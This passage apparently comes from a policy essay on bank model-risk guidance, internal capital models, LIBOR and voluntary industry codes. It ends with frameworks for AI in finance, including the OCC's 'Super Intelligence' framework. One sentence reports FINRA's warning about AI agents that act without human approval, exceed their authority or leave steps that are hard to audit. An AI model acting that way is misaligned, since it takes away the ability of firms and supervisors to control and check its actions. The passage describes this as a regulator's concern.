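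The definition of model risk has also narrowed, from "adverse consequences" to "adverse financial consequences". The earlier wording could include wrongly refusing an applicant, although the Fed and the OCC gave only examples of harm to the bank: financial loss, bad business decisions and a damaged reputation. The new wording is harder to read that way. A refused applicant may well lose money, but the surrounding text is about banks' losses, errors in their accounts and flawed financial decisions.

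The same focus affects which models get the most attention. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank judges a model's importance by its purpose and by how much business depends on it, measured for example by the size of the portfolio. Suppose one model decides on 5,000 personal loans of $2,000 each, and another on 50 business loans of $5 million each. The business portfolio is 25 times larger in dollar terms, so its model is likely to be checked more closely, although the personal loan model affects 100 times as many customers.

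Good validation can still help customers by accident. Checking whether past borrowers resemble future applicants may expose a model that has seen too few people from some group to judge them accurately. But a model can also pass the tests while it treats a group badly. Suppose the bank's 10,000 borrowers come from two groups, and the model gives everyone a 4% chance of default:

| | Group A | Group B | All borrowers |
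|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Predicted defaults | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Actual defaults | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The total matches the prediction exactly, so the outcomes analysis shows no problem, even though the model overestimated group B's risk by a third. If it makes the same error near the bank's 5% cut-off, an applicant from group B with a true 4.5% chance of default gets a score of 6%, and the bank refuses someone it meant to accept. Splitting the results by group would reveal the error, but banks aren't asked to do that in either text.

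Refused applicants are also missing from the table. The bank never lent to them, so it can't see whether they would have repaid. It could use credit bureau data, which the 2011 guidance mentions as a possible benchmark, to check how they fared with other lenders. But a bank that worries mainly about losses has more reason to study its bad loans than the creditworthy applicants it refused.

### The fair-lending bulletin that the OCC withdrew

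The OCC once connected checks on credit models with concerns about discrimination. Its bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (Bulletin 1997-24, 1997) warned about models with characteristics that might be discriminatory or might have a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a legally protected group. It also mentioned other possible problems under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Examiners were to find out whether a bank used credit scoring, alert its managers to these concerns, review its policies, and follow up where the bank needed to improve.

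In the accompanying press release, the OCC (1997) discussed fair lending alongside advice on validation, such as comparing a model's actual and expected performance. According to a summary by the trade site BankersOnline, the bulletin made bank managers responsible for understanding their scoring models, revalidating them regularly, and complying with fair lending law. An examiner who followed it would therefore ask about accuracy and discrimination together.

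The OCC rescinded the bulletin and its appendix on the day it issued the 2026 guidance. In the announcement, it described the bulletin only as a discussion of credit score modelling practices that predated SR 11-7. The withdrawal didn't change banks' legal duties, and the OCC's handbook for examiners, *Fair Lending* (2023), still has an appendix on credit scoring. But in July 2025 the OCC (2025) told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact and removed references to it from the handbook. Withdrawing the bulletin in 2026 was therefore a smaller loss than it would have been two years earlier.

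The current guidance still marks a change in how the OCC describes its work. Greenfield (2022) told Congress that the OCC supervised banks' use of AI to prevent unfair treatment of consumers as well as threats to safety and soundness. The OCC can still do both, but its guidance on models now covers only safety and soundness.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It partly fills the gap the OCC had left for generative and agentic AI. The title comes from an executive order that renamed the technology, so "Super Intelligence" includes ordinary AI. The OCC wrote the framework with AI assistance, and a human reviewed and approved it.

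The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear in two pillars.

| Pillar | What an examiner might ask about a lending agent | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the agent do? | Permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if it gets a decision wrong? | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents a wrong or unauthorised action? | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
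| Oversight | Who watches the agent, and who answers for it? | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Can the bank stop the agent and repair the damage? | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work? | Testing, documentation, supplier risk, internal audit |

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow. The OCC suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, more than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, a system that drafts refusal letters for an employee to check needs lighter controls than one that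 decides and sends the letters itself.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that customers get more attention in the OCC's framework than in the April guidance. The factors for classifying risk include the effect on customers, whether the bank can reverse a decision, and whether it can explain one. Internal reports may cover what the bank did to put right errors that affected customers. Under these factors, the model behind 5,000 small loans could rank much higher than it would by portfolio size.

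In the compliance component, the OCC says that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. It says AI can help a bank comply, but its complexity, opacity and speed can make it harder to see how a requirement applies, explain an outcome or detect a breach. A bank "may consider" compliance at every stage, from design and purchase to retirement. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the component includes no measure of fairness or test for gaps between groups.

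The framework also creates no duties. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Morrison Foerster nonetheless tells its clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider. Banks may prepare for examiners' questions, much as they did with SR 11-7, even though the OCC has disclaimed any standard. This time, however, they know in advance that a poor answer would not breach the framework.

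Better Markets called the framework inadequate within three weeks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports its main objections:

- The OCC doesn't address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, so banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending.
- It omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks.
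- It is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

The objection about refusals is mostly right. The OCC recognises that AI can make outcomes hard to explain but gives examiners no standard for an adequate explanation. However, Better Markets itself points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires specific and accurate reasons, so the borrower's legal protection doesn't depend on the framework. The objection about boards is half right. The governance component does mention boards, but only to say that they "may" set limits on AI risk and assign responsibilities, which is much weaker than the 2011 wording. On inconsistency, the OCC tells examiners that banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk, then suggests that boards may establish one.

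The OCC published a framework for these systems less than seven months after excluding them, and it plans regular updates. That weakens the argument that public authorities are too slow to write standards for AI. But the OCC could move this fast partly because it was writing advice for its own staff, and binding requirements would have taken longer.

### State examiners and the limits on criticism

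State agencies took a similar approach two months earlier. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. The April guidance mostly leaves out banks with assets of $30 billion or less. Few American banks are larger than that, and state agencies supervise about 79% of all American banks, so the playbook can reach many that the guidance mostly leaves out. However, examiners don't have to use it, and a question about AI has little effect unless the examiner can act on a bad answer.

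Federal examiners now have less room to criticize banks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the two agencies adopted new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement actions. The agencies said the standards would direct examiners toward material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation.

There is a reasonable case for this. An examiner who spends a week on missing paperwork has less time to review the loans and, as with the American meat plants, poor paperwork doesn't prove poor results.

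The case against it is that most of SR 11-7 was about process. Inventories, validation reports and audits are meant to catch a bad model before the bank loses money. An examiner who has to wait for a material financial risk may arrive too late to prevent the loss. The problem is worse for unfair refusals, which may never put the bank's finances at risk. Examiners who hesitate to raise weak validation are also less likely to find evidence of a legal violation, on which they could still act.

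### What the guidance changed inside banks

There is little public evidence on whether the guidance changed what banks do. In 2011 the Fed and the OCC wrote that many of the practices they described were already common in the industry, and in 2026 the three agencies called keeping comprehensive information on models "common industry practice". So banks do keep inventories, but some of them would have done so without SR 11-7. GAO based its 2019 decision on what the guidance could lead banks to do and didn't count any changes. The guidance also didn't prevent the "London Whale" trading losses at JPMorgan in 2012, in which a flawed risk model played a part.

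The closest thing to an examination record on fairness comes from a later GAO review of how the OCC examines banks for fair lending. The OCC had changed how it selected banks and activities to examine, and the number of examinations a year had fallen since 2018. GAO thought the changes had probably contributed to a drop in informal supervisory actions between 2018 and 2020. The OCC hadn't assessed whether doing fewer examinations made it worse at detecting poor practices at smaller banks. The drop in actions therefore doesn't show that banks were treating borrowers better.

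None of this evidence measures how SR 11-7 affected customers. When the agencies replaced it, they cited fifteen years of supervisory experience but published no figures on wrongful refusals, the accuracy of the reasons banks gave for refusals, or gaps between groups. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, six years after the Fed and the OCC, so researchers could attempt a rough test by comparing how approval gaps changed after 2017 at FDIC-supervised banks and at other banks of similar size.

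## What happened when banks' own models set their capital

Researchers have much better evidence on the models that set banks' capital than on the effects of SR 11-7, because they could compare the banks' predictions with what happened.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks tend to want less of it than the public would like, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout shift part of the cost of failure onto others. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

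### How a default estimate became a capital requirement

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on international standards for the minimum capital banks must hold. Its 1988 agreement sorted loans into broad classes with fixed risk weights. A loan to a company had a weight of 100% whether the company was financially strong or weak, and the bank needed capital worth 8% of the weighted amount. A bank could therefore earn more by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital.

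Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this. Banks could keep the fixed weights or ask their supervisor for permission to use their own models. As the Basel Committee explains, the weight in a bank's own model depends on the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the loan the bank would lose, the amount owed at default, and the loan's maturity. In the simpler version, banks estimated only the default probability and supervisors set standard values for the rest.

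Suppose a bank lends 100 million to a company and estimates a 1% chance of default within a year. The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) gives a risk weight of 92.32%, assuming the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and the loan has two and a half years to run. The bank must then hold capital of 8% of 92.32 million, or 7.39 million. If it estimates 0.5% instead, the risk weight falls to 69.61% and the capital to 5.57 million. Halving the estimate saves 1.82 million, about a quarter of the requirement, which is enough to back another 33 million of similar loans.

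| Estimated default probability | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 million | Saving from halving the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 193.09% | 15.45 million | 3.46 million (22%) |
| 1% | 92.32% | 7.39 million | 1.82 million (25%) |
| 0.1% | 29.65% | 2.37 million | 0.80 million (34%) |

Required capital is most sensitive to the estimated probability of default when borrowers are safe. Lowering the estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% reduces required capital by 0.8 million. An error that small is also hard to spot, because very few safe companies default in any year.

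German supervisors examined each model before it could affect a bank's capital, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. The bank then had to validate the model annually. This arrangement resembled the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, so it tests something much stricter than a voluntary code.

### German banks and the same borrowers

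*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 opted for the new approach of using their own models to set capital. These banks moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, partly because supervisors couldn't examine every model at once, so for several years a bank's own estimates set the capital for some of its loans but not for others.

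This allowed a comparison between banks lending to the same company. For example, a company might borrow from two of the 45 banks, one that has already moved the relevant portfolio to the new approach and one that is waiting for approval. Both estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, but only the first saves capital with a lower estimate.

Risk estimates that affected a bank's required capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not, for the same company in the same year. Correcting the lower estimates would raise the capital required for a loan to a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates and lost at least as much on them as on the others. Behn and colleagues take the interest rates as a sign that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they had reported.

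Banks underestimated defaults most for the safest loans, where required capital rises most steeply with the estimated probability of default. In the safest quarter of loans under the new approach, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. In the riskiest quarter, actual defaults were only about 1.2 times the estimate. Using actual default rates for all these loans would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This is a rough calculation from years that included a severe recession, but banks underestimated defaults in every year up to 2012, including during the recovery.

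There are several innocent explanations, and Behn and colleagues go through them:

- Banks may have moved their most optimistic models first. But they had to move nearly all their portfolios eventually, and the underestimation came mainly from loans made after the reform.
- A bank tends to win the borrowers that its model is too optimistic about, because it offers them better terms than its rivals do. This could produce low estimates without any intent. But a bank that sincerely thought a borrower was safe would probably charge less interest, and these banks charged more.
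- Supervisors may have tied banks to approved models that they couldn't update. But banks that estimated more of the inputs themselves had lower risk weights and higher losses.

The reply on interest rates is good but relies on less data. The register doesn't record interest, so the researchers worked it out from repayments and company accounts for 11,759 yearly loan observations, a small part of their sample. The reply on rigidity is weaker, because it mostly compares averages and the differences were often no longer statistically significant under stricter controls.

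None of this requires fraud. A loan officer who hears that a customer's best manager has resigned can leave that out of a new assessment. Supervisors would have noticed if an existing loan's estimate had suddenly dropped when the loan moved to the new approach, but that didn't happen. They checked models one at a time and did not see the interest rates, so they would have struggled to notice a pattern across thousands of loans.

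### American loans shared between banks

In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared banks that owned shares of the same loan, using quarterly reports from 15 very large banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate of a loan's default probability was from the median estimate for that loan. On average, the lowest bank's estimates were 25% below the median and the highest bank's were 69% above it.

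Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates. A main capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point, which could change the capital needed for a typical loan by a third. The pattern was weaker for borrowers listed on a stock exchange, whose public information leaves a bank less room for judgement.

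Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time and found that its risk estimates fell when its capital did, so the pattern doesn't seem to be just that banks with little capital are bolder and see less risk everywhere. The pattern was at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan themselves. Those banks had other reasons to take part, so it is unlikely that the pattern arose because banks bought only the loans they felt good about. Lack of skill is also a poor explanation, since it should produce errors in both directions.

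This evidence has limits that the German study avoids. A bank whose estimates fall below the median may be right, and Plosser and Santos say they did not test accuracy. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet count for capital. Banks can also disagree honestly, since *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links differences between banks' estimates for the same loan to their credit models and private information as well as their incentives.

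The two studies also differ on which borrowers' estimates were distorted most. Behn and colleagues expected the most distortion for safe borrowers, because a small change there saves so much capital, and they found it. Plosser and Santos found that weakly capitalised banks lowered their estimates more for risky borrowers, and explained that, on the same curve, a bank has to cut a high estimate by more to get the same saving. Part of the conflict may come from measurement, since gaps in percentage points tend to be bigger for risky loans. Still, if the capital incentive can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence for it, and the comparisons of the same borrower are better evidence.

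### Trading losses that exceeded the forecast

Banks also used their own models to set capital for trading. The usual measure of trading risk is value at risk, or VaR. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $50 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. A larger loss is called an exception. A bank that has an accurate model and reports its VaR honestly should average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, however much risk it takes.

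In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted exceptions in 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, which looks fine, but they had far too few in calm years and 1.52 a quarter from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter.

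The financial crisis could also explain this pattern, since a badly prepared bank might lose capital and have a failing risk model at the same time, with no wish to mislead anyone. To address this, Begley and colleagues use a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year was in the green zone, and a fifth put it in the yellow zone, with closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank that had crossed that line had already incurred most of the penalty, so further exceptions added less. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

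That helps if model quality doesn't also change sharply between four exceptions and five. It probably doesn't change enough to explain a fivefold difference, but bad models tend to stay bad, so some of the difference may come from incompetence.

The rules penalised banks for underestimating risk, but the capital saving was immediate, while the penalty came later and only if markets moved against the bank. The penalty was the weakest deterrent for the banks closest to trouble, because a bank short of capital might reasonably prefer to save now and face the penalty in a year, when raising money could be easier.

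### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out according to whether companies default. One trader in London held positions large enough to move the market. According to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, a news report on the bank's internal inquiry, the bank blamed a misguided attempt to lower its risk-weighted assets, and so the capital it had to hold, while keeping the office profitable.

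In January 2012 the office adopted a new VaR model that halved its calculated risk overnight, according to a summary of the later Senate investigation in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. A risk committee had approved the model. Yet an internal group that reviewed it found that staff did the calculations on spreadsheets, the magazine CFO reported from the bank's inquiry. The group called the process "error prone", but the bank never automated it.

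The inquiry found that the spreadsheet miscalculated how far rates had moved. It divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so a rise from 100 to 104 appeared as a move of about 2% instead of 4%. Rates therefore looked half as volatile as they were, which lowered the reported risk.

The bank withdrew the model in May 2012. It then recalculated the office's first-quarter VaR with the old method and got $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. That was roughly twice the figure the bank had first published.

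The bank's internal validators noticed the weakness in the process but lacked the power to keep the model out of use until someone fixed it. CFO also reports that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. SR 11-7, which requires validators to have influence, was nine months old when the model went live.

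The bank's supervisor, the OCC, also missed the problem. According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, the bank sent the OCC reports showing that it had broken its own risk limits hundreds of times, but officials told the Senate that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One official agreed that the new measurements should have been a red flag.

One disaster can't show how often internal validation fails. Validators who stop a bad model don't make the news.

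### What inspectors found at European banks

The ECB began reviewing euro-area banks' capital models in 2016, and its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) gives a better idea of how common these weaknesses were. In 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, inspectors recorded more than 5,800 problems and rated about 30% of them as serious. They found at least one serious problem with the estimates of default probability in 67% of the investigations of models for consumer and small-business loans.

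Internal validation was among the main weaknesses in how banks organised their work on models. Every investigation of models for counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay) found at least one problem with validation or governance, and 60% found a serious one.

The ECB expected the restrictions from its review, together with the model changes it approved during the review, to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by those models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, that means about €22 billion of extra capital. Banks' main capital ratio fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points. In its press release, the ECB (2021) attributed the increase in risk-weighted assets to banks holding more risk than they had estimated.

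But some of the increase came from safety margins that the ECB imposed because banks had too little data, for example on large companies that rarely default. The ECB also accepts that some of the problems arose because national authorities had read the rules differently or had never made them clear. It concluded that banks could keep using their models.

The wording of the rules affected what inspectors could demand. Where the rules prescribed a calculation, such as the default rate, the ECB tended to order the bank to change its calculation, but where they let banks design their own approach, it more often asked for better documentation and justification. A rule that requires only "fair" treatment would probably also leave examiners asking for more paperwork.

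### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee also limited how much a bank could gain from its models. Under the final Basel III rules, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. If all of a bank's loans are like the one of 100 million, with a standard weight of 100%, it must hold at least 5.8 million of capital for each, however low its estimates. Cutting the estimate from 1% to 0.5% still reduces the capital it needs, but cutting it further doesn't.

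The floor doesn't require inspectors to work out what is wrong with a bank's model. But it also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose loans are as safe as its model says, which gives that bank a reason to look for riskier ones. The 1988 rules had the same fault. Behn and colleagues nonetheless favour limits on banks' discretion. They doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, since banks would adapt their lending to whatever those models missed.

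The EU has been phasing in the floor since January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use a standard weight of 65% for a company without an external rating if their own model puts its default probability at 0.5% or less, so a bank's own estimate can lower its floor. The UK is due to start on 1 January 2027. In the United States, a 2010 statute already stops large banks from using models to go below the standard requirement, and the agencies proposed a new package of capital rules on 19 March 2026, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog.

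### From solvency to fairness

When a bank underestimates defaults, its shareholders eventually bear at least part of the loss. Banks still gave low estimates when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold. Unfairly refusing applicants costs banks much less, so they have less reason to judge fairness accurately than to judge risk accurately.

Errors in judging fairness are also harder to detect. Researchers could compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults and trading losses, but there is no record of whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

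The same 45 German banks, however, did not show the same bias in estimates that had no effect on their capital. This suggests that banks can judge their models fairly well when they gain nothing from a low estimate, and that the reward for low estimates caused much of the bias. No formula currently rewards a lender for reporting a small gap between ethnic groups, so a lender that measures the gap privately may well do so honestly.

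But then nothing makes the lender act on what it finds. Once an authority attaches a penalty or a permission to the lender's own figure, the lender has a reason to pick the definition of fairness, the groups or the sample that makes the figure look best. A binding rule wouldn't prevent this if firms measured their own compliance. Capital rules didn't prevent the same problem at banks, even though the rules were binding and supervisors had approved the models.

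Two techniques from the capital studies could help an examiner. The examiner could check a lender's actual decisions as well as the model it submits, since the interest rates German banks charged were a better guide to risk than the estimates they reported. The examiner could also run the same invented applicants through several lenders' models and compare the results. This would expose a lender that treats a group much worse than its rivals do, but not a bias that all of them share.

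## Codes written by the financial industry and how they were kept

The rules that let banks use their own models to set capital were binding, but no binding rules governed LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate that banks manipulated in the same years. Banks supplied the numbers used to calculate it, and their trade association ran the system.

### LIBOR

LIBOR was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. The British Bankers' Association (BBA) published it in ten currencies and for fifteen loan periods, from overnight to a year. In 2012 the government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, to review it. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) puts the value of the contracts that relied on it at $300 trillion or more.

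For each rate, each bank on a panel estimated what it would have to pay to borrow. LIBOR was the average of the estimates left after the highest and lowest quarters were removed. A bank didn't need to have borrowed at the rate it submitted, or at all.

Leaving out the highest and lowest submissions made LIBOR harder to manipulate but didn't prevent manipulation. Suppose 16 banks would honestly submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The middle eight average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.12% submits 2.90% instead, its figure is left out, but the 3.04% submission joins the middle eight and the average falls to 3.075%. A trader at that bank who owes LIBOR on $10 billion for three months saves about $250,000.

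The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, found that Barclays' traders had made at least 257 requests for colleagues to submit figures for LIBOR and its euro equivalent that would benefit the traders' positions. During the financial crisis Barclays also submitted low figures so that it wouldn't look weak. In June 2012 the bank agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million.

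Neither submitting to LIBOR nor running it was a regulated activity, so the FSA had to base its cases on links to other business that it did regulate. Wheatley proposed to change this:

- Both activities would become regulated, the regulator would approve the individuals involved, and it could prosecute manipulation.
- The BBA would hand LIBOR to a new administrator, which would look for suspicious submissions.
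- Banks would support their submissions with real transactions, keep records and undergo regular external audits.
- LIBOR would end for currencies and loan periods with too few transactions.

A Treasury minister said in HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published* that self-regulation of LIBOR had failed. By then the British Bankers' Association (2012) was also calling for more public oversight and tougher sanctions. But Wheatley, who led the review, didn't want the authorities to take over completely, because LIBOR existed mainly to benefit the firms that used it. Parliament made administering LIBOR and submitting rates to it regulated activities in 2013, and a new administrator took over in 2014. Regulation didn't save LIBOR, because banks no longer lent to each other enough to support their estimates. Regulators moved markets to rates based on actual transactions, and the last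 panel of banks, for the dollar rate, stopped submitting in June 2023.

LIBOR is an imperfect test of self-regulation because public authorities supervised the banks on the panel, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had sent the Bank of England suggestions for reforming it in 2008, four years before the Barclays settlement. Still, the aftermath weakens the argument that damage to reputation keeps an industry honest. Wheatley found no noticeable fall in the use of LIBOR after the scandal, since its users had no obvious alternative. Borrowers with few lenders to choose from are in a similar position.

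### The FX Global Code

The next scandal was in foreign exchange, where traders at several large banks had shared confidential information about clients' orders in online chat rooms and used it to move exchange rates. From 2014, regulators fined the banks billions of dollars. This time central banks and market participants wrote a voluntary code together, the FX Global Code. They launched it in May 2017 and gave firms a year to commit to it, as FX Markets' *More than 100 participants commit to FX Global Code* reported.

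A firm signs a statement that it has taken steps, appropriate to its size and complexity, to align its activities with the code. It can then have the statement published on one of several public registers. The firm assesses itself, and signing doesn't require an outside audit.

The Bank of England has signed the code and strongly encourages its regular counterparties to sign too, according to FF News' *Bank of England renews its commitment*. Regulation Tomorrow's *European System of Central Banks renews Statements of Commitment* (2025) reports that all the EU's central banks renewed their commitments in October 2025 and urged firms to follow. The FCA formally recognised the code in 2019, which makes it easier to hold traders to the code in markets that the FCA's detailed rules don't cover.

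The registers listed 1,549 statements by June 2026, up from just over 100 in the code's first year, but growth has slowed. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record only 18 new entries in 2026, apart from 120 that came from including Indonesia's existing register. The committee, which maintains the code, was still drafting a letter to large investors that hadn't signed.

A count of signatures can't show whether traders behave better. One discouraging sign in the minutes is that few trading platforms and dealers use the standard form the committee publishes for disclosing how they operate. The working group that looked into this blamed low awareness and the form's being voluntary and separate from the code. In August 2026 the committee began a survey on the code's effectiveness, but it relies on market participants' own views.

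The code shows that a voluntary standard can change quickly. Some dealers quote a price and then take a moment to decide whether to honour it. In December 2017, seven months after the launch, the committee tightened the code so that dealers shouldn't use information from the client's request to trade during that moment. The committee is now considering whether its 2027 review should address AI. Speakers on a panel at its June meeting thought that firms should also apply the code's principles to autonomous trading systems, and that the business owner should remain responsible if something goes wrong.

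### Responsible Care and codes without sanctions

Researchers have tested voluntary codes more thoroughly in the chemical industry, because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American chemical association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices on safety and pollution that every member had to accept. In its first decade the programme had no compulsory outside audit, and the association expelled nobody for breaking it.

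King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using data on about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the level expected for a plant of its size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined for the reputation.

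Members may therefore have been harder cases. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same two researchers found a large benefit when they studied accidents instead. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, or 69% of the expected number. One likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and brings lawsuits, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's account of which breaches voluntary programmes can stop.

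Codes enforced by audits or expulsion have done better. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection*, compared four trade association programmes. They found that Responsible Care tended to attract the chemical industry's dirtier firms, whereas a forestry programme whose association expelled members for breaches tended to attract that industry's cleaner firms. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American plants and found that those certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside audits, reduced their emissions faster than others. Firms chose whether to join these programmes, so neither study proves that audits or expulsion caused the difference. But a firm that plans to break a code has less reason to join if it expects to be caught.

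### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. It succeeded the National Association of Securities Dealers, whose inspection figures Ayres and Braithwaite used. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to join, so a brokerage that dislikes a rule can't leave and carry on as before. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or suspend them or bar individuals from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

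FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used them to show that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers found to have committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. So even a body with strong powers let many of them return to dealing with customers. The study can't show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, and it was possible only because FINRA makes firms disclose information they might prefer to hide.

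FINRA says its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, including AI. In 2024 it told members that a firm using generative AI to review staff emails, for example, must still supervise its business properly, which includes checking that the system is reliable and accurate. Its 2026 oversight report added warnings about AI agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or leave steps that are hard to audit. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA can punish a firm whose AI leads it to break an existing rule.

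### The American framework for AI in finance

Banks and insurers that want a more detailed code for AI can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, wrote it. More than 100 financial firms and other bodies took part, as did public agencies. In *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, Treasury officials said the framework would help protect consumers and help firms adopt AI faster.

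*Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG, explains how the framework works. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services to firms that use it. A firm first fills in a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. The stage determines how many of the 230 control objectives apply, from 21 at the lowest to all 230 at the highest. A control objective is a policy, process or step that reduces a risk, such as identifying the laws that apply to AI and building them into the firm's procedures. For each objective, a reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence that they work.

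A lender whose own models refuse loans automatically would probably belong in the highest stage. But the lender classifies itself, and a lower stage means far less work. The objectives cover fairness and transparency, and 59 of the 230 concern measurement. But the controls are only examples, so a lender can decide which gap between groups to measure and how large a gap to accept.

Adopting the framework creates no legal obligation, but the law firm ZwillGen expects it to become a reference in examinations, audits and contracts (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). Contracts may matter most. If a bank requires a supplier to meet certain control objectives, the supplier can be liable for missing them, even though the bank has promised its customers nothing. Voluntary tools can also support official principles. For example, The Global City describes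 toolkits for putting Singapore's shared principles into practice.

The framework's links to supervision have already weakened, because the banking agencies replaced one of its sources, SR 11-7, two months after the Treasury released the framework. In *Financial Services* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Treasury published voluntary cybersecurity goals, partly to "avoid heavier regulatory alternatives". These goals draw on another of the institute's standards but, by contrast, lead towards practices that a federal statute already requires of financial firms. Fair lending law gives the AI framework some similar support for credit decisions, but much less for matters such as how well a chatbot handles complaints.

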